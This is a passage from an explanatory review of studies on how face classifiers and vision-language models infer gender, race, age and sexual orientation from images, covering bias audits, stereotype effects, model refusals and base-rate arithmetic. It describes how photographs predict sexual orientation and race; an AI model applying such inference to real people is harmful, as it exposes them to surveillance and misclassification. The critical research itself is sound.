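Finally, Muthukumar and colleagues took a network they had trained on celebrity photographs and looked for the smallest part of a picture that would lead it to the same answer as the whole picture. For women, the lips, eyes and cheeks were usually enough, and for men the nose and forehead. The lips in the women's pictures often looked pink or red. The researchers suggest that the network learned to treat make-up as a sign of being female because celebrities wear so much of it. If so, it would be more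 likely to misclassify a woman with bare lips, whatever her skin tone.

### Faces altered one feature at a time

It is hard to edit a photograph of a real person to change hair length and nothing else. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem by generating faces from scratch. An image generator turns a long list of random numbers into a face. The researchers had people describe 5,000 generated faces, then used the answers to work out how to change the numbers to darken the skin, for example, while keeping the rest of the face roughly the same.

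Researchers generated 1,000 sets of eight synthetic faces, with one face for each combination of pale or dark skin, short or medium-length hair, and male or female appearance. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then judged the faces, and their view of a face's gender counted as the correct answer even when the generator had aimed for the other one. Because the faces didn't belong to real people, the experiment measures how well software matches observers' judgments and can't address self-identified gender.

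Balakrishnan and colleagues tested two gender classifiers, one trained on celebrity photographs and one on FairFace. On real pictures of politicians, both made the most mistakes with dark-skinned women, as the commercial products had. On the matched faces, skin tone had a negligible effect on the error rate, while facial hair, make-up, hair length, age and gender all affected it. Women with short hair were misclassified more often than women with longer hair, and the classifier trained on celebrities often labelled young boys female.

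The generator sometimes changed features the researchers hadn't meant to change. It often added a beard when it lengthened a man's hair, which may be why long hair didn't seem to increase the errors for men. It also tended to add earrings when it turned a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman. Nobody had recorded which faces had earrings, so the researchers couldn't correct for them. The earrings may have made those women easier to classify, which could have hidden an effect of skin tone.

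Before the analysis, the researchers also discarded faces if the workers found their gender, skin tone or hair length ambiguous. That made the comparisons cleaner, but it removed the people for whom a binary gender label works worst.

Both studies found that skin tone alone explains little. Their findings about hair differ but can both be true. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that hair length affects whether a classifier makes a mistake, while Muthukumar and colleagues found that it doesn't fully explain why classifiers make more mistakes on dark-skinned women. The dark-skinned politicians were mostly of African descent and may have differed from the others in facial structure as well as skin and hair. The generator, whose training pictures were mostly of White people, may not have reproduced those differences. To reduce errors, developers probably need training data with more short-haired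 women and long-haired men, as Balakrishnan and colleagues recommend, and with a wider range of women's faces.

### Predicting gender without the person

Gender labels can also correlate with parts of a picture unrelated to anyone's body. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested this on COCO, a widely used collection of everyday scenes. They derived each gender label from captions people wrote for the picture, then hid different parts of the pictures and trained a separate network on each version.

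They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen picture labelled female a higher "female" score than a randomly chosen picture labelled male. Random guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

| What the network received | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whole picture | 93.4% |
| Person only, on a black background | 92.7% |
| Background, with the person's outline cut out | 79.6% |
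| A list of the objects present | 75.4% |
| Person's outline only, as a white shape | 74.8% |
| Background, with a rectangle over the person | 70.8% |
| Positions of 17 points on the body | 64.8% |
| A plain rectangle showing the person's size and place | 58.0% |
| Average colour of the picture | 58.0% |

A classifier given only a picture's average amounts of red, green and blue predicted the gender label slightly better than guessing. Meister and colleagues explain that many pictures of men show them on grassy sports fields, while pictures of women are more often close-ups. People labelled female filled 18% of the picture on average, compared with 13% for people labelled male. Skateboards and ties were associated with the male label, and handbags and hair driers with the female label.

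These patterns appear in more than one dataset. A network trained to predict gender from COCO pictures with a rectangle over the person reached 60.7% on a second dataset, OpenImages, with the same kind of masking. The patterns also make gender hard to remove from images. When the researchers applied a method that deletes the pixels most revealing of gender, 76.8% of the deleted pixels were in the background.

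Meister and colleagues conclude that a gender classifier's output is close to incoherent, since it might mean "the gender expression of the person most likely to be holding an umbrella". Their figures support this when the person is hidden, but much less when the person is clearly visible. Removing the entire background lowered the AUC by less than one point. Each network was trained only on its own version of the pictures, so the 70.8% shows that the background contains information about gender, but not that a network relies on it when a person is in full view. The researchers also noticed that when the person was visible, the network was more confident about cases that went against the usual pattern, such as women playing tennis.

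The result matters most for people who are far away, facing the other way or covered by protective clothing. Software that must label these people male or female will do so partly based on the background.

### What vision-language models assume when gender isn't visible

Vision-language models learn many of the same associations. In an experiment that varied facial features step by step, *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) found that CLIP classified faces by race and gender much as people do and judged smiling faces more positively. When a picture doesn't show a person's gender, newer models often avoid specifying it, but this depends on how the user asks.

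In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) generated about 60 pictures of faceless or obscured people in each of 15 occupations. A human reviewer checked every picture and discarded any with visible signs of gender. The researchers then asked four freely available models to describe what the person in each picture was doing. Three of the models almost never mentioned gender. The fourth, LLaVA, sometimes did, and usually described the person as male.

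Then the researchers asked each model to guess, in one word, whether the person was male or female. The table shows how often the answer was "male" for six of the occupations.

| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Florist | 66% | 85% | 83% | 88% | 82% |
| Nurse | 87% | 33% | 35% | 58% | 47% |
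| Hairdresser | 92% | 88% | 88% | 97% | 92% |
| Preschool teacher | 97% | 40% | 47% | 73% | 53% |
| Make-up artist | 98% | 12% | 20% | 40% | 12% |

If a picture contains no sign of gender, the most accurate guess is the gender more common in the occupation. For American hairdressers, "female" would be right 92% of the time. The models nearly always predicted "male", so they weren't just reproducing employment statistics, and they were less accurate than guesses based on those statistics alone.

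The pictures may have been less neutral than the researchers intended. An image generator might give faceless figures broad shoulders or short hair, and only one person checked the pictures. The researchers repeated the test with real photographs and got similar results, but only for construction workers and nurses, two of the 15 occupations.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues also examined the models' internal calculations. A vision-language model divides a picture into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers, which changes from layer to layer. For each patch, the researchers found the 20 words whose representations in the model were closest to the patch's. They then subtracted the share of male words, such as "father", from the share of female words, such as "woman". A patch with 14 female and 6 male words among its nearest 20 would score 0.4.

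For firefighters, the patches were more strongly associated with "male" in every layer. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, they were more strongly associated with "female" in the middle layers, but this association shrank sharply near the final layer, and the model's output was usually "male". The researchers found no picture with the reverse pattern, in which a male association inside the network was followed by the output "female". The same pattern was weaker in a version of Qwen2-VL that had not been trained to follow instructions. It therefore seems to begin in the initial training on images and text and to grow stronger with the instruction training.

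Two interventions give better evidence that a representation causes the answer than its closeness to certain words, which doesn't prove causation. Removing the direction that separates male from female in the middle layers made "female" answers less common. Adding a female direction switched an answer from male to female, while adding a random direction of the same size did not. The researchers still can't say which part of the network weakens the female association.

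Changing the colour of one item of clothing also changed the models' gender associations. A pink hat roughly halved the male association for construction workers, and pink scrubs, compared with blue ones, more than doubled the female association for nurses. The link between pink and femininity is purely a convention, but the models have learned it well enough that it affects how they represent a figure with no visible face.

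### Asking a model to change a face

In experiments run mainly in December 2025 and early January 2026, Datta and colleagues found that the models they tested refused to identify whether someone was gay, but would edit a face to look gay. They used 1,002 computer-generated faces and made eight requests for each, combining four races with "gay" or "straight". Their instructions ruled out flags, symbols and extra people because the models had added rainbow pins and romantic partners in early trials.

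Classifiers could tell "gay" edits from "straight" ones with at least 83% accuracy. As a control, the researchers divided the "gay" edits into two random halves, and a classifier could do no better than guess which half a picture came from. Classifiers could still tell "gay" from "straight" edits when the researchers cropped out the background (85%). The difference was smaller but still clear when they used only faces with a fairly neutral expression (72%), so the models had changed both people's expressions and other features.

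In an analysis of which parts of the face mattered to a classifier, hair accounted for almost half of the total weight for female-looking faces but about a quarter for male-looking ones. Datta and colleagues connect this difference with the stereotype that lesbians have short hair. The weights depend on the classifier as well as the images, so the exact figures are less reliable than the finding that hair's weight differs between the two sets of faces.

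The edits also affected what the models wrote. The researchers gave them an edited face, without saying how it had been changed, and asked for a short description of the person as a character in a novel. The characters more often worked in fashion or theatre when the face had been edited to look gay, and were more often footballers when it had been edited to look straight. A visual stereotype of sexual orientation can therefore affect a model's descriptions even if the model refuses to name anyone's orientation.

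The race edits were even easier to tell apart. A classifier distinguished "Hispanic" from "White" versions with 99.8% accuracy, although FairFace's network had rarely agreed with its human labellers on Latino faces. The tests differ in many ways, but one reason for the gap is probably that an image-editing model can give every "Hispanic" version the same few features, while real Latinos have no such features in common.

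Datta and colleagues got a similar result for criminal records, which nobody should expect to be visible in a face. They asked the models to make people look as if they did or didn't have one. At first, some pictures had mugshot backgrounds and police placards. When the researchers forbade these, or asked for a character in a thriller, a classifier could still tell the two sets of Gemini and GPT images apart with 71% to 87% accuracy. For images from Qwen, a third model, accuracy was only 54% to 61%, so the difference between the two sets was not consistent across models.

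## Accuracy tests of commercial and general-purpose systems

Controlled experiments help explain why a classifier makes mistakes, while tests on large sets of labelled photographs measure how often it makes them and with whom. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested gender classifiers from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one existing test collection and 86.2% of another, so the researchers assembled 1,270 faces balanced by gender and skin type.

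Biometric Update, a trade news site, reports overall accuracy of 87.9% for IBM, 90% for Face++ and 93.7% for Microsoft. The services misclassified the gender of at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, nearly three times the overall error rate of the weakest service. A follow-up test found significant improvement, which suggests that much of the original error came from the software rather than from a limit on how well gender can be inferred from a woman's face.

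*Gender Shades* compared error rates between groups but kept male and female as the only labels. If a company reduced the error to 0.8% for every group, its software would still misclassify every non-binary person. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) argues that lower error rates don't address the fact that people determine their own gender. In *Towards Design Justice and Gender Perspectives*, Ferreira and Valença (2026) also conclude that accuracy isn't enough. They audited the documentation of Amazon's, Face++'s and Google's services against 19 recommended practices, one of which is to assess whether a product needs to identify gender at all. Google had removed gender labels, but Ferreira and Valença criticised Amazon and Face++ for how they treated non-binary gender and for disclosing little about their training data.

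These objections don't undermine Buolamwini and Gebru's finding. As long as companies sell software with two gender labels, it is worth knowing whether it works worse for some women than for others.

### Seven gender hashtags

*How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) tested such software on people with a wider range of genders. The study first examined ten commercial services. Eight of them classified gender, and all eight used only two values. Some results were nearly tied. For example, Clarifai scored a photograph of a young woman beside a statue 0.500002 for female and 0.49997 for male.

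For the main test, the researchers collected 2,450 public Instagram photographs that each showed one clear face, 350 for each of seven hashtags: #woman, #man, #transwoman, #transman, #nonbinary, #agender and #genderqueer. They ran the photographs through four gender classifiers, counting "female" as correct for #woman and #transwoman and "male" as correct for #man and #transman. The table gives the true positive rate for each hashtag.

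| Hashtag | Amazon | Clarifai | IBM | Microsoft | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #woman | 99.4% | 95.1% | 98.6% | 100.0% | 98.3% |
| #man | 95.4% | 98.3% | 97.4% | 99.4% | 97.6% |
| #transwoman | 90.6% | 77.4% | 94.3% | 87.1% | 87.3% |
| #transman | 61.7% | 76.0% | 71.4% | 72.8% | 70.5% |

Microsoft's 100% for #woman comes from 100 photographs, whereas every other entry comes from 350, and the paper doesn't explain why. The researchers used 100 photographs per hashtag in a separate analysis, so they may have entered the wrong total, or 250 results may be missing. The discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion, because the mean for #woman would still be 97.7% without Microsoft.

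The services differ partly in which answer they favour. Amazon did well on trans women and badly on trans men, as it would if it tended to answer "female" for ambiguous faces. Across the 700 photographs from the two trans hashtags, Amazon was right 76% of the time, Clarifai 77%, Microsoft 80% and IBM 83%, a much narrower range than for either hashtag alone. IBM's result also suggests that the best possible accuracy for pictures like these is at least about 83%, so the software's 2019 scores don't establish the limit of what can be inferred from the photographs.

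### The 0% for non-binary people

Scheuerman and colleagues also report an accuracy of 0% for #nonbinary, #agender and #genderqueer. They inferred this figure rather than measuring it, because the software can only output "male" or "female".

The difference matters because a measured rate depends on both the software and the pictures. Better training might raise the 70.5% for trans men, but the 0% for non-binary people cannot rise unless the list of categories changes. Only a test would show how accurate the software would be with a third category. The 0% therefore proves that the list leaves people out, but it is not evidence about whether a photograph can show that someone is non-binary.

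*A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) reports a test in which researchers asked a vision-language model, InternVL2, to label 5,675,715 people in AI-generated pictures as female, male, nonbinary or unclear. The model labeled 332 of them nonbinary, or about one in 17,000. The people weren't real, so the test can't measure accuracy, but it shows that a model may almost never use a category it is offered. The options in *FaceXBench* (2025), a benchmark for such models, are "Male", "Female", "Both" and "None of the above". "Both" would suit some non-binary people but not someone who is agender.

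### Hashtags as correct answers

A hashtag is closer to a self-identified category than a paid worker's guess, but it isn't equivalent to a questionnaire answer. Many of the posts had two or more of the seven hashtags. A trans man may use #man, and someone who uses #transman may also be non-binary, in which case the study still counted "male" as fully correct. SciTechDaily described the #woman pictures as showing cisgender women (women who were also classed as female at birth), but Scheuerman and colleagues warn against assuming this. The person who posts a picture may also not be the person in it. Some of Instagram's more than 41 million #woman posts probably came from photographers or clothes shops.

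The #transman figure is especially sensitive to who uses the hashtag. Some users were documenting their transition, and software may misclassify a man more often in his first months of taking testosterone than several years later. If pictures from those early months were overrepresented, accuracy for trans men in general would be higher than 70.5%. But the researchers discarded blurred, filtered and partly hidden faces, so the software might do worse on pictures from a shop's camera. The gap of 28 percentage points between #woman and #transman is too large to dismiss, but it isn't an estimate for all trans men.

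### Later tests of face classifiers

Rondina, Vinci and colleagues (2025), in *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome*, tested Amazon's and Clarifai's software on 200 web photographs of people with Down syndrome and 200 of other people. Amazon's gender labels were correct for 93% of the first group and 97% of the second, while Clarifai's were correct for 91% and 98%. Both services correctly classified only 85% of the males with Down syndrome, and all those they misclassified were children or teenagers.

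Amazon's guidance recommends a confidence threshold of 99% for sensitive uses, but about 5% of the answers for males with Down syndrome were wrong and had a confidence of 99% or higher. Image quality may explain some of the gap between the two groups, because the researchers chose some of the best-quality images in UTKFace for the comparison group.

Few tests of racial classification check the results against how people identify themselves. The Chicago Face Database allows this because its participants reported their own race and gender, according to *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025). *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* ran FairFace's network and the *deepface* library on 739 faces from the database. Two other papers give results for the same software but use other sources for the correct answers. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) quotes figures for FairFace's own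 photographs, which Mechanical Turk workers had labelled. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) used AI-generated faces and treated the race and gender in the prompt as correct.

| Who or what supplied the correct answer | FairFace network, race | *deepface*, race | FairFace network, gender | *deepface*, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 93.7% for White, 75.4% for others | 68% | 94% | not given |
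| The people pictured | 86.6% | 70.0% | 97.0% | 81.5% |
| The prompt | 95–96% | 88% | over 99% | 93% |

Both programs matched the prompts most often. The test used four races and left out Latino and Middle Eastern, which are among the hardest to distinguish from the others. An image generator may also produce a typical face for each word. A generated face has no race apart from how it looks, although the researchers say its "true demographic is known for certain". The result shows only that the classifiers and generators associate similar features with the same words.

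The 86.6% figure is better evidence, and it counts against any claim that people's racial identities are invisible, because what software inferred from a portrait matched most participants' own answers. However, the test had only five racial categories, and the database's portraits are sharp and standardised, with plain backgrounds. Accuracy would probably be lower for snapshots of a population that includes more people of mixed ancestry.

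The choice of photographs can affect gender classification just as much. *Unmasking LAION-5B* reports that *deepface* classified gender with 97.44% accuracy on the IMDB-WIKI dataset, about 16 points higher than on the Chicago portraits. A developer who relied on the IMDB-WIKI figure would expect about one mistake in 39 faces, but *deepface* misclassified nearly one in five of the Chicago portraits.

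### General-purpose models

*Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026) tested four models that can process text, images and sound. The images came from two versions of Casual Conversations, a collection of videos of volunteers. The prompts allowed only "male" or "female" for gender, and Elobaid doesn't say who supplied the gender labels.

| Model | Gender, version 1 | Gender, version 2 | Country, version 2 |
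|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.5% | 83.2% |
| Gemma 3n | 98.8% | 94.4% | 35.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 Omni | 95.9% | 95.0% | 38.9% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 95.4% | 48.8% | 17.5% |

Phi-4's accuracy on gender fell from 95.4% on one version to about 50% on the other, so a high score on one collection may not carry over to another. The country results cover six countries, so a random guess would be right 17% of the time. Gemini did far better, but the models received whole images instead of cropped faces, so furniture, clothes and other surroundings may have helped. Even so, Gemini was right for only 72% of the Mexicans and 73% of the Brazilians.

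Elobaid also asked the models to grade skin tone on a six-point scale, and counted an answer as correct if it was within one grade of the label. Qwen gave grade 3 for 99.8% of the version 2 images and scored 50%. A model could get the same score without using the images if it always answered grade 3, because grades 2, 3 and 4 all counted as correct and each grade had the same number of images.

Accuracy in classifying race depends heavily on the list of categories. *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024) reports that GPT-4o's accuracy on FairFace dropped to 68% when the test had seven racial categories instead of six. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026), two people and Gemini 2.5 Flash classified 300 generated faces by race. The two people agreed with each other a little more (a kappa of 0.786) than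 with Gemini (0.715 on average). Gemini more often chose Hispanic for faces that the people thought were White, but the people also disagreed considerably with each other about who looked Hispanic.

Models may not need a photograph to infer race. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) tested Gemini 3.0 Flash on 1,000 local elected officials in the United States, giving it only their names and cities. It identified race correctly for 90.4% of them, more than an earlier method that used both names and facial photographs. Labeling every official White would have been correct for about 65%. Gemini might have memorized some of the officials from its training data, but this is unlikely to explain most of its accuracy, because its lead over an older name-based method was smaller for officials than for ordinary voters.

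Photographs can still add information. *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025) found that GPT-5 inferred the race of social media users more accurately when it received their profile pictures as well as their names, descriptions and posts, reaching 85% accuracy with all of these. Accuracy figures are hard to interpret unless researchers say what the model received besides the photograph, because a similar score from a face alone would be more impressive.

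### When models decline to answer

A model that refuses difficult questions can look more accurate than it is. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026), a study of how models infer gender and race from names, uses a formula that applies equally well to faces:

total accuracy = share of cases answered × accuracy among the answers

In *VISTA*, Qwen2-VL refused questions for 51% of Asian faces and 35% of Black faces. If a model refused to name a race at those rates and was right 95% of the time for both groups when it answered, its accuracy with refusals counted as errors would be about 47% for Asian people and 62% for Black people.

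Most of *VISTA*'s images were AI-generated, but the difference in refusals between groups persisted when the researchers used real photographs from FairFace. No model refused an image question in Elobaid's test, which used different models and prompts that asked for an answer in a fixed format. Refusal also depends on the category. Gemini and GPT models refused 91% to 92% of the time when Datta and colleagues asked them to compare two people's sexual orientation.

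Whether a refusal counts as a failure depends on what the user needs. Someone counting the people in a picture archive is left with a missing answer, but refusing may be the best response to a question that can't be answered from the picture. In *Who Gets Counted?*, every change to the prompt that reduced refusals also made the answers less accurate. This suggests that the models had tended to decline the names they were more likely to get wrong.

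### Whether one person gets the same answer twice

Accuracy tests seldom measure whether software gives the same person the same label in different photographs. Suppose a classifier labels 97% of pictures correctly. If its mistakes are random, someone with ten pictures has a 26% chance of at least one wrong label (1 − 0.97^10). If the mistakes all involve the same 3% of people, those people get the wrong label every time and nobody else does. The second pattern would do much more harm to the people affected, but both give an accuracy of 97%.

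Other tests vary the background or the person's expression. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* tested models on the same FairFace faces, cropped tightly and with more of the background. For models that generate their answers one token at a time, accuracy on gender differed by less than four percentage points between the two versions. More individual answers may have changed, because a new mistake about one person can offset a correction for another. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* compared faces with six different expressions. FairFace's network correctly identified 97% to 100% of each gender whatever the expression, but the share of White faces it labelled White varied between 70% and 80%.

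Different models also disagree about the same picture. Girrbach and colleagues had three vision-language models label the gender of people in three million cropped web images, many of low quality. All three models gave the same answer for about 73% of the images, and a third of those shared answers were "unclear".

Products from the same company can give inconsistent results. Scheuerman and colleagues found that Amazon's gender classifier labelled a picture "female" with a confidence of 0.992, while Amazon's image-labelling tool gave the same picture that label with a confidence of 0.612.

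### Age as a comparison

A person's date of birth determines their age, so ontological instability can't explain errors in age estimation. The remaining explanations are faulty records, poor software and the epistemic limit on what appearance can reveal, since two people born on the same day can look several years apart.

NIST has tested age estimation software on 11.5 million photographs, according to Biometric Update's *ROC set new highs in NIST biometrics testing for age estimation*. The main measure is the mean absolute error, the average number of years by which estimates miss the true age. Biometric Update's *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation* reports that the lowest error in late 2024 was about 2.75 years for border photographs, averaged over both sexes and 13 ages. ROC's software had an error of 2.3 years on police photographs of people aged 18 to 24.

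Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that by May 2026, average errors and differences between demographic groups were falling among the newest entries. Part of the earlier error must therefore have come from the software. Image quality also affects accuracy, and NIST now also reports errors by the number of pixels between the eyes, according to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance*.

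An error of two or three years matters most near a legal age limit. Many shops use a rule called Challenge 25, under which anyone who looks younger than 25 must prove that they are at least 18. To show why, the table compares how many people would have to show identification with a cut-off at 18 and at 25. It assumes that the estimates form a bell curve around a person's true age, with a mean absolute error of 2.75 years and so a standard deviation of about 3.4 years.

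| True age | Cut-off at 18 | Cut-off at 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 61% | 99% |
| 20 | 28% | 93% |
| 30 | less than 0.1% | 7% |

With a cut-off at 18, 39% of 17-year-olds would get through. The higher cut-off would stop nearly all of them, but 93% of 20-year-olds would also have to show identification. NIST's measurements for Challenge 25 similarly show that a system can stop nearly all under-age people. In May 2026, the lowest false positive rate (the share of under-age people who passed without a challenge) was 1.7%, give or take one percentage point.

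Biometric Update's *NIST finds biometric age estimation effective in first benchmark, coming soon* reported in 2024 that, with suitable thresholds, age estimation might be as effective as checking the date of birth on an identity document. That may be true for keeping children out, but those thresholds would also exclude 20-year-olds whom a document check would admit.

General-purpose models do much worse at estimating age, and their errors vary widely between groups. In Elobaid's test on version 2 of Casual Conversations, Gemini came within five years of the recorded age for 63.1% of people overall. The figure was 88% for those aged 18 to 29, 40% for those in their thirties, 50% for those in their forties and 74% for those aged 50 or over. Rondina and colleagues found that Clarifai labelled some adults in their twenties and thirties with Down syndrome as aged 3 to 9. An age check using such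 software could repeatedly turn away an adult well over the limit.

Gemini was right about gender for 97.5% of people in the same collection. Comparing this with its accuracy on age is a little unfair, because a random guess at gender is right half the time. Still, gender was easier to infer than age even though it is a less stable category, so critics can't assume that software will be inaccurate just because a category is unstable.

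Age checks have a reliable fallback, because people near the age limit can show a document with their date of birth. Gender classification has no equivalent. For example, if a camera labels Sam, who is neither male nor female, as "male", Sam's driving licence would only change the label to "female".

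## Studies that report high accuracy: sexual orientation, politics and race in X-rays

Several studies report that software can predict sexual orientation and politics from images of faces, and race from X-rays, better than chance. Few people would expect a face to reveal either trait, and radiologists generally believe that an X-ray doesn't reveal a patient's race. These studies are the best evidence against the blanket claim that identity can't be seen in images.

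### Sexual orientation from dating profiles

Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University published the best-known of these studies in 2018. They collected 35,326 photographs of white Americans from public profiles on a dating website. About half showed people seeking partners of their own sex, whom the researchers labelled gay.

Kosinski and Wang cropped the pictures to the face and ran them through an existing network trained to match faces, which turned each picture into about 4,000 numbers. A statistical model then learned how those numbers tended to differ between gay and straight people. In *Author Note*, a reply to their critics, they stress that they built no new surveillance tool. Ordinary face-matching software already produces numbers that can be used to predict sexual orientation.

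Wang and Kosinski measured success by the area under the curve (AUC). Here, the AUC is how often the model gives the gay person the higher "gay" score when it compares one gay and one straight person. *A Replication Study* (Leuner, 2019) lists the main results.

| Who or what judged | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| People | 61% | 54% |
| Network, one photograph | 81% | 71% |
| Network, five photographs | 91% | 83% |
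| Positions of facial features only, five photographs | 85% | 70% |

Extra photographs of the same person improve accuracy because they average out a passing expression or bad lighting. The remaining signal could be the shape of the face or a habit such as always wearing glasses. The model also worked on Facebook pictures of about 900 gay men, so it hadn't just learned the conventions of one website.

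When Wang and Kosinski averaged the faces that the model rated most likely to be gay, the men had narrower jaws, longer noses and less facial hair than the straight average. The women had larger jaws, wore less eye make-up and wore baseball caps more often. The researchers linked the face shapes to prenatal hormone theory, which attributes homosexuality to unusual hormone levels in the womb. In their reply, they say their findings fit the theory but don't prove it.

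### Grooming, glasses and camera angle

In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Google researchers Agüera y Arcas and Mitchell and Princeton psychologist Todorov argued instead that the model could have relied on how people present themselves. They asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes/no questions about their appearance, habits and sexual orientation.

The survey answers suggested ordinary reasons for several differences that Wang and Kosinski had linked to hormones. Among men under 31, straight men were 75% more likely than gay men to have a beard or moustache, but the difference disappeared in one group of men in their forties, which suggests that fashion was the reason. Straight men also had slightly darker faces. Wang and Kosinski had mentioned testosterone as a possible cause, but the survey found that straight men were 29% more likely to work outdoors,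 which could also explain the difference.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues then tried to guess women's orientation from the survey alone. If only one woman in a pair wore eyeshadow, they guessed that she was the straight one, and otherwise they tossed a coin. This rule was right for 63% of pairs. Six more questions, including ones about hair length, lipstick and glasses, raised the figure to 70%, almost the same as the network's 71% from one photograph. Choosing the taller woman as the lesbian was right only 51% of the time, even though very tall women were more common among lesbians.

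The questionnaire result shows that grooming could explain the network's accuracy with women, but doesn't prove that it does. The network may have reached 71% using facial features such as the jaw, even though the questionnaire reached 70% using details such as eyeshadow. The critics gave no comparable figure for men, for whom the network was more accurate.

They also proposed that the apparent difference in jaws might come from the camera angle. A camera held low makes the chin look larger and the forehead smaller, and straight men may take more selfies from below. The face-matching network was supposed to ignore such differences but didn't do so completely. Tom White, a researcher in New Zealand, used its output to tell smiling faces from neutral ones with 92% accuracy, and to pick out every face turned to the right in a test of 576 images.

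Evidence from human judges also suggests that the cues come from how people present themselves. In an early study, people recognised gay men from Facebook pictures with about 58% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 52% with pictures that the men's friends had posted.

### A replication with 25 pixels

John Leuner, a master's student at the University of Pretoria, repeated the work with 20,910 photographs from dating websites. The people came from many countries, and most were white or Asian. (His table lists 4,738 gay men but only 4,666 photographs of them, so at least one count is wrong.) He tested one model that used the face-matching network and another that used the positions of facial features, then added a third that used each picture shrunk to five by five pixels.

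| What the model received | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Face, one photograph | 68% | 77% |
| Face, three photographs | 78% | 88% |
| Positions of facial features, one photograph | 62% | 72% |
| Picture of 5 × 5 pixels, one photograph | 63% | 72% |

Leuner therefore confirmed, on new people, that dating photographs contain information about sexual orientation, but his detailed results differed from the original study's. Wang and Kosinski's models were more accurate for men, while his were more accurate for women. The outline of the face was one of the best clues in the original study but among the worst in Leuner's, where the eyes were the best. If hormones shaped the faces of gay people in a consistent way, the same features should probably have mattered in both studies.

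The results from the blurred pictures are even harder to explain by bone structure. Twenty-five pixels can't show the line of a jaw, yet they predicted sexual orientation as well as the measured positions of facial features did. Leuner found that the pictures of gay and straight people differed in brightness, which might come from make-up, lighting, photo filters or the type of phone.

Dawei Wang, a different researcher from the Wang of Kosinski and Wang, found the same kind of pattern on a dating website in *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022). Wang masked all but a thin border of background in each photograph and could still classify orientation better than chance. Three numbers, for a picture's brightness in red, green and blue, were also enough. Kosinski and Wang cite both studies as successful replications. The accuracy did replicate, but both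 studies also show that much of the information may have little to do with the face.

Leuner also checked the cues that critics had proposed. When he balanced the photographs so that half the men in each group had facial hair, the network's score barely changed, so facial hair can't explain much of its accuracy. Balancing glasses made no difference either, but he could run that test only on men, and the gay and straight men in his collection wore glasses equally often. Among the women, 20% of lesbians and 4% of straight women wore glasses, so glasses might have helped the network there, but he couldn't test this. Head angle correlated only weakly with sexual orientation, at most 0.16.

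Leuner then tried the models on portraits of the three critics, each photographed once to look stereotypically straight and once to look stereotypically gay. Each model gave the same answer for both pictures of each person. Leuner put the odds of this happening by chance at 1 in 512, but his calculation assumed that the three models' results were independent, even though all three had processed the same six photographs. The lighting, background and clothing were also similar across the photographs. He left open how much of the accuracy came from biology and how much from grooming and lifestyle.

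An anonymous reanalysis has also raised doubts about the original data. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, described it in a blog post, *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, but had not checked the work. The critics shuffled the records in the files that Wang and Kosinski had posted online, repeated the selection of photographs, and got AUC scores below 57%. The posted files contain random noise to protect people's identities, though supposedly too little to matter. The critics may also have made a mistake, such as shuffling the labels without the matching face data, which would reduce the model to guessing. Leuner's results don't depend on these files, so they would still support the basic finding even if the critics were right.

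### From pairs to a crowd

A score for pairs is weak evidence of how well the software can classify a single person. Each pair contains exactly one gay person, and the software only has to choose between the two. People in a crowd aren't paired this way, and most of them will be straight.

Suppose that 5% of 1,000 people belong to a group. Software flags 80% of the members, and correctly passes over 80% of everyone else.

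| | People | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 50 | 40 |
| Others | 950 | 190 |
| Total | 1,000 | 230 |

Only 40 of the 230 people it flags are members, or 17%. The general formula, where *p* is the group's share of the population, is:

share of flagged people who are members = (*p* × true positive rate) ÷ (*p* × true positive rate + (1 − *p*) × false positive rate)

In the example this is 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.19), or about 17%. If the crowd had equal numbers of members and others, 80% of the people the same software flagged would be members.

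Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018) made this argument against the study in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*. If 4% of people are gay and the software is right about 90% of gay people and 90% of straight people, only 27% of those it classifies as gay would be gay. For that share to reach half, software that identified every gay person would also have to be right about roughly 96% of straight people.

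Kosinski and Wang accept the arithmetic but reply that nobody has to flag so many people. In their example, 70 of 1,000 men are gay, and their model ranks all 1,000 by score with the accuracy it reached using five photographs of each man.

| Men with the highest scores | Gay men among them | Expected from a random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47 | 7 |
| 30 | 23 | 2 |
| 10 | 9 | less than 1 |

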